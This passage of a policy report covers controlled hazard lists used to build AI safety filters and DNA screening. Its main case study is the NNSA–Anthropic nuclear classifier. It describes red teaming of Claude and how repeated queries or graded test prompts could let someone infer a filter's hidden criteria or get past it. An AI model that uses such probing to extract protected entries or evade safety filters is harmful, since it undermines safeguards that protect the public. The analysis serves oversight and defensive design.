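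The notice applies to agency staff, not companies, but the security standard has a similar effect on a company that has agreed to follow it. An AI assistant that receives a list entry is processing CUI, so it has to run on protected equipment. The engineer may therefore use an assistant installed on the team's isolated server, but not a public chatbot, even one the company itself sells.

### Whether a filter built from the list is CUI

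The finished filter is harder to categorize than the list. A conversation classifier is an AI filter that labels exchanges as concerning or benign. It consists largely of numbers that engineers adjust until it labels their examples correctly. Someone who opened the file would see no entries from the list, but a different list would have produced different numbers.

A filter the company holds is CUI if it contains government information or the company made it for the government, provided that a law, regulation or government-wide policy covers it. Neither Part 2002 nor Notice 2026-01 explains how to apply this test to a trained model.

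One argument for treating the filter as CUI is that information keeps its status when it changes form, as a paraphrased entry does. If someone can work out by querying the lock filter that it screens for temperatures well below freezing, the filter contains that entry in a usable form. The argument is stronger if the government paid for the filter, since the company then made it on the government's behalf.

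Someone who stole a copy of the filter could try questions on it until one passed, without the company noticing. That is a good reason to guard the filter closely, but it doesn't make the filter CUI, because the legal test does not depend on harm.

On the other side, a company that builds a filter for its own chatbot is making a product for itself. The law behind the category also may not cover the product, since a statute that protects facts about a lock's weakness does not obviously extend to software that sorts conversations. And the agency shared the list so that the company could run a filter, which the company might never deploy if every running copy had to stay on a protected server.

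The answer probably depends on how the company builds the filter.

| Method | Could someone recover an entry? | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Matching phrases copied from the list | Yes, by opening the file | CUI |
| Putting the entries in the written instructions of a general language model | Yes, from the instructions, and perhaps by persuading the model to repeat them | The instructions are CUI, but the model without them is not |
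| Training a classifier on conversations that engineers wrote from the entries | Perhaps, after many test questions | Unclear; the training conversations are CUI if they reveal entries |
| Building a filter from public sources and using the list only to measure its errors | Very unlikely | Probably not CUI, though test results that reveal entries are |

The company could test the third kind of filter before deploying it. Suppose the list has 40 entries, and a group of testers working only from public sources correctly guesses 12. A second group, equally skilled, can also query the filter for a week. If the second group guesses 13, the filter reveals very little, but if it guesses 31, the company should handle the filter as CUI. The testers may learn real entries, so the agency would have to approve them as recipients first.

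If the filter is CUI, the company will have trouble in three areas:

- **Deployment:** every server that runs the filter must meet the security standard. A company with thousands of servers in several countries would probably keep the filter in one protected place and send conversations there. Only the verdict would come back. This would slow down replies, and a fault there could leave the whole service unprotected.
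- **Contractors:** a firm that hosts the filter, or maintains it, may need a place on the dissemination list.
- **Customers:** a bank or hospital that runs the company's model on its own computers could not simply receive a copy of the filter. It would have to send its conversations back to the company, which it may refuse to do for privacy reasons, or use the model without the filter. A company that lets anyone download its model could not include the filter at all.

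If the filter is not CUI, the company can install it anywhere, but the agency loses much of its control. The company could sell or publish the filter, and the agency might struggle to prevent this by agreement, because agencies are not allowed to restrict unclassified information outside the CUI programme.

Whatever its legal status, a deployed filter's decisions reveal something about its criteria.

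Companies rarely want to settle such questions alone. Kyzer (2026) wrote in *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved* that contractors still struggle to establish what information they must protect and who is responsible for identifying it. The agency that designated the list should therefore decide in writing, before the engineers start, which methods produce CUI. Under the specimen terms, the test is whether a user could extract an entry. If the agency waits until the filter is finished, the company may have to choose between an expensive rebuild and a filter that it can't give to half its customers.

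### Penalties for weak protection

An agency that finds a company protecting the list poorly can use the remedies in its contract, such as withholding payment, ending the contract or declining to extend it. It has less power over a company that received the list for free. It can stop sending updates and, if the agreement allows, require the company to destroy its copies. The law on which the list's CUI category is based may also contain penalties.

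The government's strongest financial enforcement tool is the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law against contractor fraud. If a company requests payment knowing that it hasn't taken the security measures its contract requires, the government can treat the request as a false claim. A private citizen, often an employee, can bring the case on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money recovered.

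In November 2026 two related defence and aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million, the largest settlement so far in a cybersecurity case under the act. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) describes allegations that the companies stored controlled information with a cloud provider without checking its security and had no written security plans for some of their systems. Consultants had allegedly told them that dozens of required controls were missing. They would have scored −59 and 21 under the department's scoring method, which has a maximum of 110.

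The companies did not admit liability. Their parent, Ingersoll Rand, said it discovered the problem after buying ILC Dover in June 2024 and corrected it by October (Starks, 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*).

Smaller failures can also be expensive. The Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims* (2026) announced a $2,042,518 settlement over a single network that allegedly fell short of the NIST standard between April 2020 and December 2023. A former employee who brought the case received $375,823.

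The act punishes false claims for money, so it probably does not apply to a chatbot company that signs a memorandum, receives a safety list free of charge and protects it badly. Such a company does not bill the government for the work. That could change if the company also sells its chatbot to an agency under a contract with security requirements for CUI. An agency that wants the act as a deterrent may therefore prefer to pay for the work, even if the company would have done it for free.

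### How weak protection comes to light

Employees reveal many of these failures. By Arnold & Porter's count, whistleblowers started 11 of the 17 cases the Justice Department has settled under the cybersecurity fraud initiative it began in 2021, and most of them had worked in security or information technology. A former security director started the ILC case. He said he had raised the problems internally without result and had lost his job for it. He received $2.35 million of the settlement, and the company appears to have paid another $180,000 to resolve his retaliation claim.

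People in such jobs are well placed to notice when a company protects a list badly, so the agency should tell them whom to contact. However, they may be unable to report problems anonymously if only six engineers have access to the list.

These cases provide little evidence of how often controlled information leaks. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) points out that the government's allegations against ILC did not identify any particular attack or breach. A thief who copies a list leaves the original in place, so the company may never find out. The agency could give each company a version with small, harmless differences in wording. This would identify the source of a leaked copy, but only if the copy turned up.

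An audit can find missing safeguards before a theft occurs. The Cyber AB, which accredits the outside assessors for CMMC, told the department's task force in its response that there is "absolutely no substitute" for third-party checks. The Cyber AB has an interest in more assessments being done, but the ILC case supports its view, because the companies had failed to submit proper self-assessments.

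Even a good audit describes a company only as it was on the day of the visit. SimIS's *Pentagon CIO on CMMC Reform* quotes Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, as saying of CMMC that "compliance doesn't equal security". The day after a company passes, an engineer could copy the list into an unprotected folder to meet a deadline.

An auditor also examines only the systems the company has declared. At the chatbot company, these would be one server and six laptops. If the company has decided that its filter is not CUI, the auditor will probably not ask whether anyone can extract entries from it. An auditor cannot check what an engineer remembers after moving to a competitor.

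The agency could ask the company to store a decoy list of invented entries the same way as the real one, and hire testers to try to steal it. A successful theft would show the company which weakness to fix, but even if the testers fail, the real list may be vulnerable to someone with more time, or to one of the six people who can already open it.

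## Using a controlled list: the nuclear risk indicators and the filter built from them

The clearest public example of a government list becoming an AI filter concerns nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the US nuclear stockpile, wrote a list of warning signs, and Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, built a conversation classifier from it. The list remains secret, but Anthropic has published enough about the classifier to allow some checking.

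### From secret tests to a list the company could read

The work began in April 2024, when NNSA specialists started red teaming Claude, which meant trying to make it give information that could help someone build a weapon. They worked in a Top Secret computing environment, and Anthropic believed that nobody had used a leading AI model in one before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The agency tested Claude 3 Sonnet first and then its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025.

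The setting mattered because a good test question can contain a secret. In a Top Secret environment, a specialist can ask about a classified detail and see whether the model confirms it, without the question reaching the company's ordinary servers. But engineers without a clearance cannot read the results. Anthropic did not disclose the findings to the public either, so outsiders do not know whether Claude gave any dangerous answers.

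After about a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic started to build a safeguard. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators, based on what its testers had learned, for distinguishing conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency had written the list at a level it could share with the company's staff. Writing for uncleared readers from the start probably works better than cutting down a classified document, which can leave gaps that hint at what was removed.

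Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a filter that labels conversations as they happen, and the company announced the filter in August 2025. In November 2024, Axios had asked whether such safety testing partnerships would continue after the change of president. This one continued for at least the first seven months of the new administration.

### What "controlled" means here

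Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's national security policy work, told WIRED in October 2025 that the list is "controlled but not classified". She considered this crucial because it lets Anthropic's technical staff and other companies use the list.

Neither Favaro nor Anthropic's announcement named a CUI category, so the list's legal status is unclear. Some entries could be unclassified controlled nuclear information, and others might fall under the Export Controlled category. Or Favaro may have used "controlled" in its everyday sense, meaning only that Anthropic has agreed not to share the list.

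If the list is unclassified controlled nuclear information, the Department of Energy's access rules and civil penalties apply to it, but if only an agreement protects it, the company's duties depend on wording that neither side has published. Another AI company that wanted the list would need to know which applies before letting its engineers see it. The NNSA could publicly state which applies without revealing any entries.

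### Testing with invented conversations

Anthropic then had to test the filter, but each side had information to protect. The NNSA could not fully explain why a given question was dangerous, because the explanation might be classified, and Anthropic did not want to give its users' conversations to a national security agency.

They got round this by inventing the conversations. The procedure had five steps:

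1. The NNSA supplied some example prompts.
2. Anthropic used these to generate hundreds of new ones, some concerning and some benign, each with an expected label.
3. Anthropic ran the prompts through the filter and sent the results to the agency.
4. NNSA staff checked whether the filter's scores matched the expected labels.
5. Anthropic adjusted the filter in response and repeated the cycle.

A company spokesperson told FedScoop that the final test set contained more than 300 prompts. FedScoop's article, *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, also reported that the prompts were generated for privacy reasons.

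The method works because a specialist can judge an answer without giving the reasons for it. In the invented case of the Alder lock, an official who knows that the lock fails below −12°C could label a prompt about putting a lock in a freezer "concerning". The engineers would learn that the filter had misclassified the prompt, but not about the brass pin.

Enough of these replies could still reveal the secret. Suppose the engineers sent in nine prompts, identical except for the temperature, which fell from −8°C to −16°C one degree at a time. If the official marked only the last four as concerning, the engineers could work out the threshold. An agency can reduce this risk by choosing the prompts itself, or by returning a total score for each batch instead of a verdict on each prompt. But a total gives the engineers less information for improving the filter, so the agency has to balance the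 filter's accuracy against secrecy.

The use of invented prompts also limits what the test can show. Anthropic generated them from the NNSA's examples, and the agency also wrote the list that the filter applies. A good score therefore shows that the filter matches the agency's view of what a weapon builder would ask. It is weaker evidence that the filter would catch a real weapon builder, who might use slang, write in another language, or spread the questions over several weeks.

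In its account, Anthropic also does not say whether the engineers kept some prompts aside for the final test. If they tested the filter on prompts they had already used to adjust it, the score is probably higher than it would be on new prompts.

### What the results imply

Anthropic reported that the filter detected 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, flagged none of the benign ones, and correctly labelled 96.2% of all prompts. The two kinds of error are easy to confuse, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) carries a correction stating that the 5.2% were harmful conversations labelled benign, not benign ones labelled harmful.

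The company did not say how many prompts of each kind it used, but the published percentages allow an estimate. Since the filter raised no false alarms, every error was a harmful prompt that it missed. Those misses made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2), or between 71% and 75% allowing for rounding.

A set of 300 prompts would then hold about 219 harmful and 81 benign prompts. The true total was slightly different, because the number of misses has to be a whole number. The smallest set above 300 that fits all the percentages has 312 prompts, including about 80 benign ones and 12 harmful ones that the filter missed.

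The headline accuracy of 96% depends heavily on this mixture. A filter that flagged everything would have scored 73% on the same test. Among a million real conversations of which ten are harmful, a filter that flagged nothing would score 99.999% while missing all ten. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how the filter performs in use, and the two error rates need separate attention.

The test is fairly informative about how often the filter misses harmful prompts. The filter missed 12 of about 230, which is consistent with a true miss rate of about 3% to 9% for prompts like those in the test.

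The test gives much less information about false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags a fraction f of benign prompts, the chance that it gets through 81 of them without a mistake is (1 − f)^81:

- With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would pass 92% of the time.
- With a rate of 1%, it would still pass 44% of the time.
- With a rate of 3.7%, it would pass just under 5% of the time.

By the usual convention, the upper bound is therefore 3.7%, though the true rate may be far lower.

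The range matters because weapon builders are rare. The table assumes a million conversations, ten of them harmful, and a filter that catches nine or all ten.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Flagged conversations for each harmful one caught |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 37,000 | About 3,900 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | About 106 |
| 0.001% | About 10 | About 2 |

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flagged conversation, reviewing those in the first row would take about a year and a half of full-time work, and those in the second about two weeks. A company could handle the smaller workload, but with the larger one it would have to ignore most of the flagged conversations or find another way to sort them.

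The table overstates the number of false alarms if the million conversations are ordinary ones. The benign prompts in the test dealt with nuclear subjects, and the filter is much less likely to flag a recipe than a question about reactor fuel. Suppose that only one conversation in a thousand involves anything nuclear, and that the filter never flags the rest. Even at a rate of 3.7%, there would then be about 37 false alarms in a million conversations, which is easy to manage. Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare but gives no figure, so nobody outside the company can tell which calculation is more accurate.

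A larger test would settle much of this. To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the company would need to run the filter on about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm. It could easily take these prompts from physics courses, hospital leaflets and newspaper articles, and they would reveal nothing about the list.

### False alarms in real use

Anthropic ran the filter as an experiment on a share of Claude's real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the filter flagged some users who were only discussing the news. Anthropic had taken its test results to suggest that the filter would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. News was perhaps easy to overlook when writing benign test prompts, and such a test depends heavily on whether its writers can imagine what users will ask.

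Anthropic corrected these errors with a second step that it calls hierarchical summarisation, in which an AI system summarises flagged conversations and reviews many of them together. A question about how long a country would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb looks worrying on its own. But if hundreds of users ask nearly the same thing in the week of an air strike, and most mention the strike, they have probably been watching the news. According to Anthropic, this step correctly identified the wrongly flagged conversations as harmless.

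This step has two weaknesses that Anthropic does not discuss. It relies on comparing users with each other, so a weapon builder who asks questions during a crisis is harder to distinguish from other users. It also comes after the filter has flagged a conversation. That is good enough when the filter only monitors conversations, but if the company used the same filter to block answers, a student of international relations would be refused before the summary could show that their questions were harmless.

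Anthropic's red teamers also provided some evidence that the filter catches concerning prompts. They deliberately sent Claude such prompts as part of their routine work, without knowing the filter was running, and it flagged them. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red teamers did not write their prompts with the filter in mind. But for the same reason, they were not trying to get past it, as a careful attacker would. Anthropic did not say how many prompts they sent or whether the filter missed any.

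### Whether the government tested the right thing

In WIRED's article, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry, doubted that the tests could show much. She argued that if Claude had never learned any sensitive nuclear data, its failure to reveal secrets would not prove that the NNSA had asked thorough questions. In her view, a filter based on this inconclusive result and common nuclear knowledge is insufficient.

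She is right about the tests, because with the findings undisclosed, an outsider cannot distinguish a model that has no dangerous knowledge from one whose dangerous knowledge the testers failed to draw out. The objection is less damaging to the filter, which looks for signs of what a user is trying to do. A weapons specialist can recognise a dangerous question whether or not the chatbot can answer it. The list also draws on NNSA staff's knowledge of which subjects matter, which did not depend on Claude.

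A model may also give a weapon builder some help without secret data. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government then classified his work. Phillips selected and connected facts that anyone could look up, and current AI models are good at that. But building a real weapon would also require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a model cannot supply.

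AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) defines the objective of nuclear safeguards as deterring the spread of nuclear weapons through early detection of the misuse of nuclear material or technology. A filter that classifies conversations can flag a person asking about enrichment, but it cannot detect such misuse, such as uranium going missing from a plant. Treating the filter as a substitute for inspections would be a serious mistake, though Anthropic has not suggested that it is one.

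Anthropic replied to Khlaaf that much of its safety work aims to prepare for future risks, and that the filter is an example. Later events give this answer some weight, because a company that waited for proof of danger before starting to build a filter would have been late. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, several leading companies have added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices make such weapons.

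But these findings concern chemistry and biology, where the materials are easier to obtain, and do not show that a chatbot has made nuclear weapons easier to build. An appeal to future risks can justify almost any safeguard, so it has to be weighed against the safeguard's drawbacks. For this filter, the drawbacks seem modest: some specialists' time, some monitoring of users and a few false alarms.

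### Whether companies should have such information

Khlaaf also asked whether largely unregulated private companies should have access to very sensitive national security data. AI companies are always looking for new training data, and a partnership with a weapons agency might give them some they could not get elsewhere.

As far as the public accounts show, this project gave Anthropic little of that kind. The classified testing took place in a government environment, the NNSA decided what went into the list, and the list contained nothing classified. This was more cautious than giving the company's staff clearances and access to the files.

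Some sensitive knowledge did pass to the company, though, through the entries, the example prompts and the agency's corrections. The list would have been useless without it. A company could misuse all of these, for instance by training its chatbot on them. The specimen terms for the Alder lock list forbid that. The actual agreement may well do the same, but neither side has released it. Publishing the clause on permitted use would address part of Khlaaf's concern without harming security.

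### What an outsider could check

Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, took the risk seriously but told WIRED that so much of the work is classified that it is hard to know what difference the filter has made. The public cannot see the filter's criteria and has to take them on trust. Stephenson wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which dangers it had in mind.

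The risk of helping attackers is a fair reason to withhold the entries, but it does not apply to most of the information an outsider would want.

| Subject | What Anthropic has published | What it could add without revealing an entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | The filter monitors a percentage of Claude's traffic | The percentage, and which products and customers it leaves out |
| **Test set** | More than 300 prompts and three percentages | The number of prompts of each kind, and whether engineers had used them to adjust the filter |
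| **False alarms** | One example, from news about the Middle East | The number in every million conversations, before and after summarisation |
| **Missed conversations** | 5.2% in the synthetic test | Results from testers who tried to get past the filter |
| **Upkeep** | An account of the first version | The dates of the latest update to the list and the latest government test |

Coverage may be the most important of these. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards, which the company disclosed in a risk report in August 2026. However accurate the filters were, they could not catch anything in conversations they were not applied to. Likewise, if the nuclear filter covers a fifth of all traffic, a detection rate of 94.8% means it catches 19% of harmful conversations.

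An outsider could also test the filter directly. A university physics department could write a few thousand questions that its students might ask, and Anthropic could run them through the filter and report how many it flagged. The questions should all be harmless, so that the results reveal nothing about the list.

Missing entries are harder to check, since only someone who knows the secrets can tell what the list leaves out. A cleared specialist from outside the NNSA could compare the list with the classified record and publish a short verdict, for example that it covers most of the routes to a weapon. If the specialist finds a serious gap, that verdict should stay secret until the agency has fixed the gap. Readers would still have to trust the specialist, but they would no longer depend only on the two organisations that built the filter.

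Anthropic already publishes this sort of information about other weapons. Its September system card gives the scales outside experts used to rate the model's help with chemical and biological weapons, from 0 for nothing beyond a textbook to 4 for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two of the chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Readers can see from that disagreement how uncertain the assessment is without learning any chemistry. The card's table of contents lists sections on chemical and biological evaluations but none on nuclear ones. The NNSA's testers could use the same kind of scale, although the agency might object that foreign governments would learn something about what Claude can do even from a score.

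Use by other developers would also provide evidence, because each would test the filter on its own users. Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and its spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. No other developer appears to have announced a filter built from the same list. Some may be using one without saying so, since companies have little reason to advertise which filters they run.

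### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the relationship between Anthropic and the government broke down because Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons, a dispute unrelated to the filter. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a "supply chain risk".

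The order also reached the Department of Energy. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 employees. A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

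Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. The results conflict:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Federal district court in San Francisco | Temporarily barred the administration from enforcing the ban on Claude |
| April | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation under the other statute while the case continued |
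| August 27 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Set aside the designation under the first statute |
| September 25 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one |

The statutes define a supply chain risk differently. The statute in the San Francisco case requires an adversary who engages in sabotage or subversion, and the judge found that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith is not such an adversary. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The statute in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority there held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the company's motive,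 according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged that ruling.

Neither decision forbids the NNSA to work with Anthropic. The designation that survived lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) noted that it does not bar the company from the rest of the government. The NNSA is part of the Department of Energy. But a national laboratory that also does work for the Pentagon would have to keep Claude out of that work, and its managers might find it simpler to avoid the company altogether.

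It is unclear whether the cooperation has continued. The Department of Energy does not seem to have announced the outcome of its review, and there is no public confirmation that the NNSA still tests new Claude models or updates the list. In an announcement about the department's Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in scientific research, Anthropic listed the nuclear filter among its "past projects" with the department. That could mean that the work had ended, or only that the first version was complete.

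The filter does not depend on whether any agency uses Claude. Anthropic has the list and runs the filter on its own servers, so it could have kept the filter running throughout the dispute. But it needs the NNSA to keep the filter up to date. Engineers can measure false alarms on their own, but they cannot tell whether a new technique has made the list incomplete, or whether a more capable model now gives answers that the 2024 models could not.

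The Washington ruling may also make other companies more cautious. The NNSA helped Anthropic detect certain uses of Claude, while the Pentagon treated the company's limits on other uses as a threat. The cases differ, since the nuclear filter scans the public's conversations and the Pentagon objected to limits on its own work. But the majority considered what a supplier does to its product, not its reasons. A company that builds a weapons filter with one agency's help would be wise to agree in writing on how the filter will apply to government customers, some of whom must discuss weapons for their jobs.

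An agency that shares a list should also decide in advance what happens if the government and the company have a dispute. Under the specimen terms for the Alder lock, the company must destroy its copies of the list when the agreement ends. If the agency let the agreement lapse because of an unrelated dispute, the company might also have to switch off a filter built from the list. The agency could avoid this with a clause that lets the company keep running the filter, and keep receiving urgent corrections, for a year after the agreement ends.

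## Screening DNA orders without publishing what is screened for

Companies that make DNA to order needed lists of warning signs before AI companies did. A customer sends a sequence written in the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four nucleotides in DNA, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. A responsible company first compares the order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that could contribute to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

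In 2002 researchers assembled an infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA that cost more than $10 per base pair (a letter and its partner on the opposite strand). Since then the price has fallen more than a thousandfold and the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024).

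If an order matches a sequence of concern, the company looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Many suppliers follow a common procedure through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a voluntary group whose members make an estimated 80% of the world's synthetic DNA. Gammack, who works for a DNA supplier, wrote in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a company that skips screening may win the order.

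### Lists of organisms and lists of functions

The simplest lists name organisms. The US select agent list is a public list of pathogens and toxins that the federal government regulates because they could severely threaten health or agriculture. According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023), HHS advised suppliers in 2010 to look for sequences from select agents or from organisms on the Commerce Control List, which is also public.

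Under federal guidance, as summarised by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a supplier applied the lists by checking each 200-nucleotide window of an order. A window was a sequence of concern if its best match was to a regulated organism, unless an identical sequence also occurred in an unregulated organism. The exception matters because related organisms share many genes, most of which have routine functions such as building cell walls.

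A list of organisms is still a rough guide to danger, because it covers harmless genes from regulated organisms and leaves out harmful genes from unregulated ones. The exception can also fail. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that work to build a set of test sequences turned up parts of disease-causing genes that also occur in unregulated organisms, and it warns that such a match does not make a sequence benign.

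The alternative is to judge a sequence by what it does. *Categorizing Sequences of Concern by Function* proposes, as a starting point, that a sequence is of concern if it makes a different microbe better able to harm its host. Thousands of sequences meet this test, but biologists have studied most of them only in the original pathogen and have to assume that they would work the same way in another microbe. According to *Annotation of Functions of Sequences of Concern*, researchers have also called genes "virulence factors" when a pathogen merely needs them to stay alive, which can overstate the danger.

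A list of functions would let a supplier clear the routine genes of a dangerous bacterium and stop a harmful gene from an obscure one. But it would be more hazardous to publish than the select agents list. That list includes anthrax, which an attacker already knows is dangerous, whereas a list of functions would identify the few genes that matter among the thousands that don't. Quist thought officials could classify this kind of expert selection even when every item came from public sources.

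Specialists disagree about how much secrecy would help. The developers of SecureDNA, a screening system with a secret database, told outside reviewers that most known hazards are already in public documents, and that secrecy matters mainly for the few new ones that are not yet widely known. The resulting review, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025), still considers secrecy an important goal, partly because the database also contains a selection of mutated versions of each hazard. Signature Science (2024), a company that sells screening, is more open about its own database of sequences from over 200 pathogens. It cites the scientific literature for its assessments so that outside experts can check them.

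### The November 2026 policy

The White House issued its first binding rules on screening in April 2024, as a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace them. The replacement was 15 months late. In the meantime, the old framework was due to change on October 13, 2026, from judging sequences by resemblance to judging them by function. Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that less than two weeks before that date, the government still had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

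On November 5, 2026, the White House published the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy's main changes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, as does CITI Program, a provider of research training, in *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

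| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Shortest stretch to screen** | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| **Choice of screening tool** | The supplier chose one and largely vouched for its own compliance | The supplier must use a screener that NIST has verified |
| **What counts as a sequence of concern** | The supplier applied a federal definition | NIST maintains a list and an algorithm |
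| **Benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory** | Covered their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| **Reports to the authorities** | Suppliers reported suspicious orders | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

Researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from "Adherent Suppliers", which HHS will name on a public list. These suppliers must verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act.

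The requirements start in phases and take full effect in October 2027. NIST may not receive the funding it needs for its part. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford University said that NIST had a lot to do in a short time, though he considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

It is unclear who will be able to read NIST's list, or whether NIST will mark any of it as CUI. The names of the select agents are already public, so the question concerns any entries based on function. If an existing CUI category covers those entries, or the White House provides the basis for a new category, NIST could mark them DL ONLY to limit access to verified screeners.

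CUI status would not protect the entries from Freedom of Information requests. Unless an existing statute exempts them, Congress would probably have to pass one that does.

### The bills before Congress

Congress could add such protection to one of several existing screening bills. Those bills mainly address a different weakness. NSTM-6 covers only buyers with federal funding, so a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

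In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741). It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes three other bills. Of these, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act is the most clearly relevant to a secret list, because it would have NIST write standards for operational security as well as accuracy. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would require similar screening within the state.

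The gene synthesis industry largely supports a law requiring screening. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) drew on interviews with gene synthesis companies and found that many favour mandatory screening. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for such a law, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) gives the background). Companies that already screen would gain from a rule that makes their competitors pay for it too, though they may still be right to support one. NTI wants Congress to merge S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

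### Four ways to share the list

Whoever writes the list, suppliers have to be able to check orders against it. There are four main ways to arrange this.

| Method | Who can read the list | Who sees the customer's order | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish the list** | Anyone | The supplier | Attackers can read it too |
| **Give it to vetted screening firms** | The firms' staff | The supplier, and the firm if it runs the check | Each firm is another place from which the list can leak |
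| **Keep it on a server that answers queries** | The server's operator | The supplier and the operator | Customers have to trust the operator with their trade secrets |
| **Use cryptography** | Whoever compiles the entries | The supplier | The system is complicated, and several organisations have to run it honestly |

Publication has worked for lists of organisms. The Common Mechanism, a free and open-source screening program, has been available since May 2024, according to Paris Peace Forum's *Safeguarding gene synthesis*. A small supplier in any country can download it without permission. The program looks for the best matches to regulated pathogens and identifies benign genes that a supplier can clear. In *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), its developers named the cost of building screening tools as one barrier to wider screening.

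It would make sense for NIST to give its list to vetted screening firms, since it is going to verify screeners anyway. A handful of firms can screen orders for hundreds of suppliers, so few recipients could leak the list. If the entries are CUI, each firm would have to meet the CUI security standard.

With a query server, there is only one copy of the list. But the server's operator receives every order, including sequences for drugs that a company has not yet patented, so a supplier that promises its customers confidentiality may refuse to send orders to it. The operator also has to watch for people who submit long series of queries to work out what is on the list.

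### How SecureDNA hides both the order and the list

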